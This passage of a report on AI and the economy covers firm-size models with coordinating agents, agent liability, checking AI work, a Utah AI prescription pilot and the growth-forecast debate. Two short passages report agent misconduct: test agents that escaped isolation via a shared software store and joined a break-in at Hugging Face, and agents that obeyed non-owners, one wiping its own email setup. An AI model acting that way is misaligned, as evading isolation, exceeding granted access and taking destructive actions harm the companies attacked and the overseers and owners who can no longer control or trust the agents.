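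Their main example has two tasks, coding and writing. Coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers score the reverse. A team's competence is the harmonic mean of its average scores on the two tasks, so its weaker skill limits its competence. A coder or writer alone has a competence of 1.8, but a team with equal numbers of each has a competence of 5. An AI that scored 3 on both tasks would be more competent than any of these people alone, but less competent than the mixed team.

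Output per worker also depends on the number of workers, $m$:

$\dfrac{F}{m} = L \times e^{1.75\,m/(1+m)} \times (1+m)^{c-1}$

Here $F$ is the firm's output, $L$ is its competence and $c$ is its members' average coordination. The middle term is the gain from dividing up the work, which soon levels off. The last term combines what workers gain from their colleagues' output with what they lose by splitting their attention among more people. When $c$ is below one, the losses eventually win, and output per worker peaks at a size of

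$m^* = \dfrac{1.75}{1-c} - 1$

Competence doesn't appear in this second formula. Making every worker twice as good at the tasks doubles output but leaves the best size unchanged. The table shows how better coordination affects a firm with a competence of 5.

| Coordination | Best size | Output per worker |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (the coders and writers) | 6 | 13.8 |
| 0.9 | 16 or 17 | 19.6 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 27.1 |
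| 0.999 | 1,749 | 28.5 |
| 1.04 | No limit | 38 with 1,000 workers, 50 with a million |

When coordination is above one, a larger firm always produces more per worker than a smaller one. This removes the limit on firm size that Coase described, and in a large enough market a single firm takes over. But the table also shows that better coordination increases firm size much more than productivity. As coordination rises from 0.75 to 0.999, the best size grows almost 300-fold while output per worker only doubles.

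Imas and colleagues distinguish four kinds of AI by their ability at tasks and at coordination. They use "ASI" for a system that is better than every person at both and has crossed the coordination threshold.

| Kind of AI | Competence | Coordination | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI | At least that of the average person working alone | Below the threshold | AI firms of about seven copies; everyone keeps a job, but wages fall |
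| Supercompetent | Better than everyone at both tasks | Not above the threshold | Cheaper output, still from firms of about seven copies |
| Supercooperative | Not the best at every task | Above the threshold | One giant firm in the large market; people still work in the small one |
| ASI | Better than everyone at both tasks | Above the threshold | One giant firm in the large market; human coordinators lose their jobs |

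Superhuman general intelligence could fall into the second or fourth row. A machine that was better than everyone at mental tasks but worked badly with its own copies would make goods cheaper without producing the giant firm.

Human firms can also disappear before AI reaches the coordination threshold. In one variation, the AI scores 4 on both tasks while its coordination rises gradually from 0.80. At about 0.85, all-AI firms become cheaper than all-human firms, and the number of specialists with jobs drops from twelve to zero. The human firms lose their customers without anyone having persuaded the firms to change how they work.

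These examples come from a model and are not forecasts. Imas and colleagues call their formula a little ad hoc, and say that regulation, competition between AI providers, limited capacity and rigid supply contracts would probably prevent one firm from taking over in practice. The model also leaves out construction times and people who refuse to sell.

### How well do agents work together now?

Today's agents coordinate poorly in the tests that Imas and colleagues cite. In experiments in 2026, Toby Ord found that a team's output grows roughly as the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, so ten times as many agents produce only three to five times as much. In the model, that would put their coordination well below the threshold of one. The estimate does not count the value of finishing sooner, which is a main reason for using a team.

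Other studies found that teams of agents failed on 41 to 87 percent of tasks, often because agents misunderstood one another or lost information when passing work on. Some of those studies are from 2025, so the failure rates may be out of date. But in September 2026 Noam Brown of OpenAI said getting agents to divide work productively was still hard, and attributed less than a tenth of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents.

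Agents can also coordinate on the wrong thing. During security tests in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a shared store of software and turned it into a message board. They exchanged 70,000 messages, many based on false beliefs about how the test scored them. About 700 of them then took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and more coordination would have made this worse.

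Better rules for how agents work together might help as much as better models. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes a system in which agents bid for the chance to act, gain or lose virtual money according to what they contribute, and gradually specialise. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggest in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* that AGI may arrive as a society of agents that can do more together than any single model. People would then have to learn to govern that society.

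### Identity, records and liability

Suppose an AI agent orders $2 million of pipe for a water project. The manufacturer has to know who the agent works for, whether it has authority to spend the money, and whom to sue if nobody pays. Hadfield and Koh observe that markets rely on legal institutions, built for humans, to settle such questions. The Qin state in China imposed surnames in the fourth century BC to tax and conscript its population. Companies have to register before they can sue or be sued, but there is no equivalent for AI agents yet.

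One solution is to register every agent to a person or company that is legally responsible for its actions. But courts rarely hold people responsible for events they could not foresee or control, and an agent with a very general instruction could do many things its owner never imagined. Another solution is to treat agents like corporations, which can be sued in their own name. Each agent would then need assets that a court could seize.

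Hadfield and Koh also expect agents to need records of their past behaviour, which other parties could check before dealing with them, and perhaps licences to work in law, finance or infrastructure. A permanent record discourages cheating, but it could also shut out an agent for a single accident, and an agent might learn to falsify it.

An experiment from early 2026 shows why authority matters. Clark's *Import AI 447* describes how 20 researchers tried to trick a group of agents that had their own email accounts and computers. The agents often carried out requests from people who were not their owners, so a factory would be unwise to accept a large order from such an agent. After repeated requests to delete an email containing a secret, one agent found that it couldn't and wiped its own email setup instead.

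A superhuman system would be harder to trick. But agents could bypass slow human institutions only after those institutions adopted the rules.

### Who checks the work?

When a machine does the work, someone may still have to find out whether it did it properly. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that this checking will replace intelligence as the main limit on growth. Their model compares two costs for each task:

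$\text{cost to automate} = \dfrac{H}{K A} \qquad \text{cost to check} = \dfrac{w\,t}{S}$

In the first formula, $H$ is the difficulty of the task, $K$ is computing power and $A$ is the stock of knowledge that the machine can use. In the second, $w$ is an expert's pay, $t$ is how long a mistake takes to show, and $S$ is the expert's experience. Doubling computing power halves the first cost but does not change the second.

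The value of $t$ varies widely. A programmer sees some errors in milliseconds, while an investor in a new company may wait years to learn whether the decision was good. Catalini and colleagues think this explains why AI first caught on for chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can judge in seconds. They worry most about tasks that cost little to automate but too much to check.

Firms have a reason to automate such tasks anyway. Suppose checking a case costs $20 and catches every mistake. Without checks, one case in 1,000 goes wrong and does $50,000 of damage, of which the firm pays $10,000. The expected damage is $50 a case, so checking is worthwhile for society. But the firm's expected loss is $10 a case, so it saves money by not checking. If the firm had to pay for all the damage, it would save money by checking.

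A second AI is less useful for checking the first if the two share blind spots. A checker might miss 10 percent of errors at random. If it also shares the blind spots behind half of the first system's errors, it misses that half and a tenth of the rest, or 55 percent in total. Different kinds of system would make better checkers than copies would.

There may also be fewer people able to check AI work in future. People learn to judge work by doing it, and Catalini and colleagues fear that automating junior jobs will leave too few experienced people later. Experts who correct an AI system's work can also provide training data for the systems that replace them.

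The model does not fully support the paper's conclusion. It treats unchecked work as contributing nothing to production, but unchecked answers from a system that is right 99 percent of the time would be very useful for most purposes. Its equation for useful work multiplies the agents' labour by the share that people can check. If that share stays at 20 percent, ten times as many agents still do ten times as much checked work. Checking becomes a hard limit only if the share keeps falling, or if people have to examine every item. Clark found the paper full of fun ideas but suspected that AI had written parts of the theory, and the acknowledgements thank four chatbots for their work on the manuscript.

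A superhuman system could make its answers easier to check by breaking them into steps that people can follow, or by proposing tests that expose mistakes early. But feedback on some outcomes, such as five-year survival, would still take years.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026, Utah approved a small pilot that allows Nolla Health to use AI to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that the service starts at $4.99 a month and that physicians' oversight loosens in three stages. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin.

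The last column of the table shows what a record with no serious errors would establish with 95 percent confidence, assuming physicians notice every serious error and later patients resemble earlier ones.

| Patients | What the physician does | What no serious errors would rule out |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription | An error rate above about 3% |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions afterwards | An error rate above about 0.6% |
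| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

In the first stage, the physician can stop a bad prescription before the patient uses it. In the second, a review can only limit the harm, and in the third, no physician looks at most of the decisions. In return, the patient gets a quicker answer and the company needs far less physician time. If a physician costs $150 an hour, a two-minute review costs $5, slightly more than the cheapest monthly fee. A service at that price could hardly afford to have a physician check every decision indefinitely.

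Acne is a sensible place to start because it is rarely dangerous, patients usually know within weeks or months whether a treatment is working, and they can stop using a cream that irritates their skin. The same schedule would be reckless for a cancer drug. Even for acne, 500 patients are too few to reveal rare mistakes. If the AI did serious harm to one patient in 3,000, there would be only a 15 percent chance of seeing a case among the first 500.

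The state had to consent before any of this could happen. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes licensing rules for one use by this company, for 12 months from the day the service opens. It states that Utah is not endorsing the product. Other laws still apply, and patients who suffer physical harm can seek compensation under any law that the agreement does not waive.

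### People who can refuse

The law reserves many acts for people, no matter how capable a superhuman system is. Only citizens can vote in national elections in most countries, and only a human judge can send someone to prison. A legislature could change some of these rules, as Utah did with prescriptions.

Owners can refuse as well. A firm run entirely by AI would still have to buy land for its factories, and a farmer might not want to sell at any price. A government can force a sale in some cases, but officials have to decide to use that power. A clever planner might get round this farmer by finding a different site or a power line route that crosses fewer farms, but probably couldn't avoid everyone who would see the line and might object to it.

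Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* takes a more cooperative approach, exploring how AI could help people bargain with one another on a much larger scale. Krier works on AI policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. If AI made negotiation easier, people could complete many deals that now fail because nobody has time to arrange them, though the farmer would still have the right to refuse.

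Bargaining through agents could also fail. Hadfield and Koh note that a negotiator does better by seeming less desperate for a deal, and that people may be able to choose how stubborn their agents are. If the farmer and the power company each tell their agents to insist on at least 60 percent of the gain, they will reach no deal, even though both would have been happy with half.

### Bottlenecks worth keeping

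A superhuman system could remove many of these obstacles if people let it, but some of the obstacles are useful. Removing an approval step makes the system faster, but it also removes a chance to catch errors and a chance for the people affected to say no.

For errors, the benefit of having a person check each decision is roughly

$p\,d\,L - (1-p)\,f\,M - k$

Here $p$ is the chance that the machine is wrong, $d$ is the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and $L$ is the loss from an error. The reviewer also overrules a share $f$ of right answers, with a loss of $M$ each time. The review itself, including the delay, causes a loss of $k$.

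Suppose the machine is wrong 2 percent of the time, a reviewer catches 60 percent of its errors, and each error costs $5,000. Catching errors then saves an average of $60 per case. If the reviewer also wrongly overrules 5 percent of right answers, at $200 each, that costs about $10 per case. The review itself costs $20, so the net benefit is $30. If a better machine is wrong only 0.2 percent of the time and the other figures stay the same, catching errors saves only $6 per case. That is less than the $10 lost by overruling right answers, so the review would be harmful even if it were free.

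As machines improve, there is less reason to have humans check for ordinary errors, but no less reason to seek the consent of the people affected. Residents may want a vote on a new reservoir even if the machine's plan is excellent, because it is their valley and they may care about things that nobody told the machine about.

Rare disasters are another reason for caution, because copies of one system can all make the same mistake at once. Hadfield and Koh mention the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, which automated trading probably made worse. The market lost about $1 trillion in value in 15 minutes, though it recovered most of that the same day. American regulators responded by requiring short pauses in trading when a share's price moves too fast. These pauses are deliberate bottlenecks that do very little harm.

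Other deliberate delays do a lot of harm. If a treatment would save 10,000 lives a year, an extra year of review leads to 10,000 more deaths, which is a net loss unless the review prevents something comparably bad. Steps that humans must carry out also limit how much machines can speed up a project. If approvals take up a tenth of a project's time, speeding up everything else can make the project at most ten times as fast.

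A human check can also become a formality. At the software company that doubled its output, people increasingly approved changes without comment. A physician who has to approve hundreds of prescriptions an hour delays and signs each one, but probably exercises little judgement. The physician's time would be better spent on a small sample, or on the cases where the machine's confidence is lowest.

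Competition makes useful checks hard to keep. A firm that waits for human approval may lose business to one that doesn't, and countries may face the same pressure. So checks that protect outsiders usually need a law that binds every competitor.

People could keep much of their control with less delay by setting limits in advance instead of approving each step. A city council could vote once on the budget for a new water main, the streets that crews may close and the compensation for local businesses. It could then let a superhuman system run the project within those limits, and keep the power to stop it.

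## Why do economists and technologists expect such different growth?

People who agree that a machine could run a city's water project, and that the council should let it, can still disagree about how fast the economy would grow as a result. Forecasts of the growth AI will add over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percent a year, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). The gap between those extremes comes to nearly a quadrillion dollars by 2035.

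### The forecasts side by side

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects 14 studies, mostly by economists. Twelve forecast that AI will add less than 3 percentage points to annual growth. The other two forecasts, 18 and 30 percent, come from models in which machines eventually do nearly all work. One model is by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, and the other is GATE, from the research group Epoch AI.

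Technologists tend to give their figures in interviews and essays. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) quotes Amodei and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Anthropic has also published three scenarios, which the Cambridge economist Diane Coyle describes in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026). *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed academic economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public.

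| Who | When | Period or condition | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daron Acemoglu | April 2024 | Next 10 years, with AI taking over 4.6% of tasks | 0.07 points added to productivity growth |
| Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel | June 2024 | Next 10 years, same method with more generous inputs | 0.68 points added to productivity growth |
| Five surveyed groups | Winter 2025–26 | By 2030, all things considered | 2.5% |
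| Experts in the same survey | Winter 2025–26 | If AI surpasses people at many mental and physical tasks | About 4% |
| Moll and Imas | September 2026 | Next 10 to 15 years, with AI's abilities exploding | 4% to 5% |
| Anthropic | 2026 | "Modest", "substantial" and "extreme" scenarios | 2.4%, 5.4% and 15.4% |
| Amodei | February 2026 | What AI could bring | 10% to 15% |
| Korinek and Suh | March 2024 | Machines do all work within 20 years | 18% |
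| Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | The decade ahead | 30% or more |
| Epoch AI's GATE model | March 2025 | By 2035, on the model's default settings | 30% |

The first two rows show additions to growth, and the rest show total growth. Not all of the figures are forecasts. Moll and Imas call 4 to 5 percent a reasonable baseline, not a forecast. Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, has said he does not personally expect American growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years.

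The median answer in the survey was 2.5 percent in every group, including employees of AI companies, so the groups are not as clearly divided as the idea of two camps suggests. At least up to 2030, the people building AI seem to expect much less growth than the most quoted technologists do.

### Doublings and tenfold rises

Moll and Imas recommend asking how much richer people will be in 15 years, and only then working out the growth rate. If income is to reach $M$ times its present level in $T$ years, it has to grow each year by

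$g = M^{1/T} - 1$

| Growth a year | Income after 15 years | Income after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.3 times today's | 1.8 times |
| 4.7% | 2 | 4 |
| 10% | 4.2 | 17 |
| 16.6% | 10 | 100 |
| 30% | 51 | 2,600 |

A country that doubles its income in 15 years has done extremely well, but doing so requires average growth of only 4.7 percent a year. If growth stays at 2 percent for the first five years, it has to average 6.1 percent over the next ten to reach the same level.

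This is a useful check on careless forecasts, but it doesn't show that high forecasts are wrong. Most people would find a tenfold rise in 15 years hard to believe, but their sense of what is believable comes from a world in which people did all the thinking.

### How Acemoglu gets such a small number

Acemoglu's calculation is short. He took an estimate that AI could affect 20 percent of the tasks in the American economy, and another that firms would find it profitable to automate 23 percent of those within ten years. Multiplying the two gives 4.6 percent of all tasks. AI saves 27 percent of labour costs on each, and labour makes up a little over half of total costs, so productivity rises by about

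$0.046 \times 0.27 \times 0.57 = 0.7\%$

over the whole decade. Aghion and Bunel kept the method but read the evidence for each input differently, and got roughly ten times as much. They also compared AI with earlier technologies, which gave 0.8 points a year if AI resembles computing and 1.3 if it resembles electricity.

These inputs describe the AI of 2024. If AI instead took over 40 percent of tasks within ten years and saved 80 percent of the labour cost on each, total costs would fall by 18 percent and productivity would rise by about 2 percent a year. Even if all human labour became free within the decade, costs would fall by 57 percent and productivity would rise by about 9 percent a year.

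So assuming better machines and faster adoption can raise this method's estimate from almost nothing to at most 9 percent. Anyone who expects 15 or 30 percent must also expect something the method leaves out, such as machines that build more machines or speed up research.

Acemoglu still considers adoption slow. In August 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that there was little evidence of wide adoption beyond coding, and that employment in customer service had barely changed.

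### How growth could explode

The usual reason growth doesn't explode is a shortage of workers. A firm that keeps adding machines while its workforce stays the same gets less from each one. If machines could do all the work, that limit would disappear, and the economy would grow at the rate

$g = sA - \delta$

where $s$ is the share of output that people invest, $A$ is the yearly output from each dollar of capital, and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. Economists call this an AK model, because output is simply $A$ times the stock of capital, $K$.

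Whether that growth is explosive depends on how productive capital is and how much of their output people invest. Suppose a dollar of capital produces 33 cents of output a year, people invest a quarter of what they produce, and 5 percent of the capital wears out each year. The economy then grows only 3.3 percent a year, even though machines do all the work. If a dollar of capital produces 75 cents instead, growth rises to about 14 percent. If people also invest half of their output, it reaches 32 percent.

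*Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu's 2023 review, identifies three forces that could produce such growth:

- Increasing returns. Doubling the machines and the workers doubles output, and if the extra workers also produce new ideas, output more than doubles. People can't buy more human workers with that output, but they could buy more AI ones.
- A fast-growing AI workforce. Computing power can increase much faster than a population.
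- Rapid automation itself. If automating the economy raises output tenfold, growth averages 26 percent a year when the change takes ten years and 4.7 percent when it takes fifty.

Erdil and Besiroglu then consider nine objections, including regulation, bottlenecks in production, the difficulty of aligning AI and the pace of automation. They find most of them unlikely to be decisive. Several would only delay or reduce explosive growth. They conclude that explosive growth is plausible if AI can replace human labour broadly, but that nobody should be highly confident of it. They leave open how strictly governments would regulate AI and how severe the physical bottlenecks would be.

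The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* calls the review a useful thought experiment with a limited method, and objects to its reliance on AK models. The objection is fair, because the model's conclusion follows almost directly from assuming that machines can replace everyone.

### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas accept the theory, writing that nothing in standard growth models keeps growth in single digits, and they expect AI's abilities to keep exploding. But they claim that double-digit growth in the next 10 to 15 years needs five things to happen together. How many of these would a superhuman system bring about?

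| Condition | If machines are superhuman at all mental work | If they are superhuman at all physical work too |
|---|---|---|
| Fast automation across the whole economy | Hands-on work still limits it | Construction time and permission still limit it |
| High spending on whatever machines produce | Still in doubt | Still in doubt for land and for services people want from people |
| Buyers for the output, and firms willing to invest | Still in doubt | Still in doubt |
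| No cyberattacks that destroy a lot of value | Depends on who has the best systems | The same |
| Explosive progress because AI automates research | Experiments still limit it | Mostly met, apart from waiting |

Spending is the least obvious condition and possibly the hardest to meet. Suppose output of automated goods grows by 20 percent a year, output of everything else grows by 2 percent, and people spend half their money on each. The economy then grows by 11 percent. But automated goods get cheaper, and if their share of spending falls to a tenth, growth falls to 3.8 percent, even though the machines are improving as fast as before.

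Some important earlier technologies now make up only a small share of the economy. Coyle cites William Nordhaus's finding that people had to work three hours to buy an hour of good reading light in the mid-nineteenth century, but less than half a second by the late twentieth. Yet electricity generation is now only about 2 percent of British GDP, and printing 0.5 percent. Coyle expects AI's share of GDP to shrink in the same way as people spend more on relationships, trust and handmade things.

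Each technology in her examples did one kind of work. A system that could do nearly everything would leave fewer kinds of work for the money to move to. Much would depend on how many people insist on a human teacher or nurse when a machine does the job better, and nobody has good evidence on that.

A shortage of buyers could also limit growth. In Korinek and Suh's scenario, wages fall by about 85 percent. Anthropic's extreme scenario has 12 percent unemployment, and 18 percent among people who do mental work. However, the income from the machines' output would go to their owners, and demand would hold up if they spent or invested it. Very fast growth would require them to invest a great deal, and they might hesitate if they expected robots to be far cheaper next year or a government to tax the profits heavily. A superhuman adviser couldn't make the owners invest, though it could suggest sensible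 policies.

Cyberattacks look less likely to stop fast growth on their own. In the weak-link example with ten equal tasks, cutting one task to a tenth of its level lowered output by 47 percent. A month of that would reduce the year's output by about 4 percent. That would be a disaster by ordinary standards, but an economy growing 15 percent a year would make up the loss in about three months. Attacks would have to be frequent, or do lasting damage, to keep growth in single digits.

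Double-digit growth may not require research. The forum analysis of factories that build factories estimated growth of at least 26 percent a year with no new technology beyond the robots themselves. The other four conditions may therefore be enough, provided that machines can do every physical job.

A list of conditions that must all hold can also make an outcome look less likely than it is. If each of the five conditions had a 70 percent chance and they were independent, the chance of all five would be 17 percent. But they aren't independent, since a world that automates its whole economy quickly has probably automated research too.

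Even so, Moll and Imas have good reasons for their view on timing. If a machine became superhuman at every mental task tomorrow, it would still need robots, power stations and customers, and 10 to 15 years is not long to build the robots and power stations.

### A bet on 15 percent

Moll has bet money on his view. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms that he and Andrew Ho agreed on in August with three people who expect faster growth, including William MacAskill, who co-wrote *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*.

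The fast-growth side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, real American GDP per person is at least 15 percent above its highest level in any quarter at least a year earlier. Using the previous peak prevents a mere recovery from a recession from counting. An economy that shrinks by 10 percent and then grows by 20 percent ends up only 8 percent above where it started. The population includes only humans, even if official statistics someday include AI systems.

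The fast-growth side staked $60,000 against $240,000, so it breaks even if the chance of such growth is 20 percent. MacAskill and his partners presumably think the chance is higher and Moll and Ho think it is lower, but neither side has to be close to certain. The fast-growth side may also need better odds than it seems, because an extra $40,000 would matter less in a country that had suddenly become much richer.

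The bet's outcome won't show whether 4 to 5 percent is a good baseline, because Moll would win even if growth reached 12 percent, in which case his economics would have been wrong.

### Paid to find common ground

Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (August 2026) examines why years of argument had changed so few minds. Its main evidence comes from a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022.

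The tournament had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The experts came from several fields, and only about 30 answered the questions on AI risk as AI specialists, according to Hadshar, who helped write up the results. Participants made forecasts alone and then in teams, and the organisers gave prizes for well-argued explanations. Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, so the organisers also rewarded people for correctly predicting what the other participants would say, which gave everyone a reason to understand the opposing side.

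Superforecasters and AI experts estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in a single year before 2100. Over months of paid discussion, the median superforecaster's estimate fell from 5 percent to 2.5 percent while the median AI expert's stayed at 25 percent, so the gap widened from fivefold to tenfold.

The 25 percent figure is shaky, though. In a survey after the tournament, 23 AI experts gave a median answer of 5 percent to the same question, close to the superforecasters' 3 percent. Few AI experts had answered it before, so a handful of people may account for much of the gap between the two groups in the tournament.

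The institute then tried a more intensive approach, described by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. In April and May 2023, it brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. They read background material, argued online and held one-to-one video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view.

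This follow-up was about catastrophe, not growth. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would wipe out humanity or permanently ruin civilisation by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Three of the six people who lowered their estimates attributed the change to growing attention from governments and the public, so some of the fall was not due to the sceptics' arguments.

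Both exercises compared good general forecasters with people who specialise in AI or its risks, rather than economists with technologists, though Asterisk's headline might suggest otherwise. The results are still decent evidence that people can understand each other's arguments about AI very well and hardly change their minds.

### What is left to disagree about

Differing forecasts of AI's abilities explain less of the disagreement than one might expect. In the follow-up study, the sceptics gave a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95 percent of economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the worried group gave an 88 percent chance. In the 2026 survey, too, people disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. Acemoglu is an exception, since his low figure depends on AI being useful for few tasks.

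The pace of adoption matters more. A tenfold rise in output would be an explosion if it took ten years, but only strong growth if it took fifty. How easily machines can replace people, land and materials matters at least as much. Jones and Tonetti's simulations range from slow growth to an explosion, depending on how easy this replacement is assumed to be.

The remaining explanation is the steadiness of past growth. American income per person has grown by roughly 2 percent a year for a very long time, through electricity, antibiotics and the internet. Growth hardly changed as computing became cheaper after 1970, although Conversable Economist suggests that anyone who had foreseen how cheap it would become might have expected an unrecognisable economy. *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* (InvestmentNews, 2026) reports a suspicion among the researchers behind the 2026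 survey that respondents anchored on such figures.

Annual growth of 2 percent looks less like a law over a longer period. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* describes three phases: millions of years of almost no growth, about 10,000 years of slow growth after farming began, and about 200 years of fast growth since the Industrial Revolution. Growth can't always have been 2 percent, because someone living on $2,000 a year in 1800 would then have had ancestors living on $38 a year in 1600, which is too little to survive on.

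Besiroglu made this argument in *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate with Matt Clancy in Asterisk, and added that China, South Korea and others have grown at double-digit rates. Clancy calls growth of 20 percent a year pretty unlikely in *Does Advanced AI Lead to 10x Faster Economic Growth?*, while Besiroglu thinks it is pretty likely once AI can do every kind of human mental work. Clancy granted that growth had sped up as sharply before. But two accelerations in 10,000 years are a small sample, and the East Asian countries were largely adopting technology that richer countries already had.

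The August 2026 article concludes that the arguments on both sides are too weak to overcome people's starting beliefs. For example, suppose a new piece of evidence is three times as likely to appear if explosive growth is coming as if it isn't. Someone who gave explosive growth a 2.5 percent chance should raise that to about 7 percent, and someone who gave it a 25 percent chance should raise that to 50 percent. Both have reasoned correctly, but the gap between them has grown from 22.5 to about 43 percentage points.

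Much stronger evidence would bring the sceptic and the believer closer together. If the evidence were 200 times as likely in a world heading for a growth explosion as in one that wasn't, the sceptic would put the probability of an explosion at 84 percent and the believer would put it at 98.5 percent. No economic model provides evidence that strong, but several years of rapidly rising growth might.
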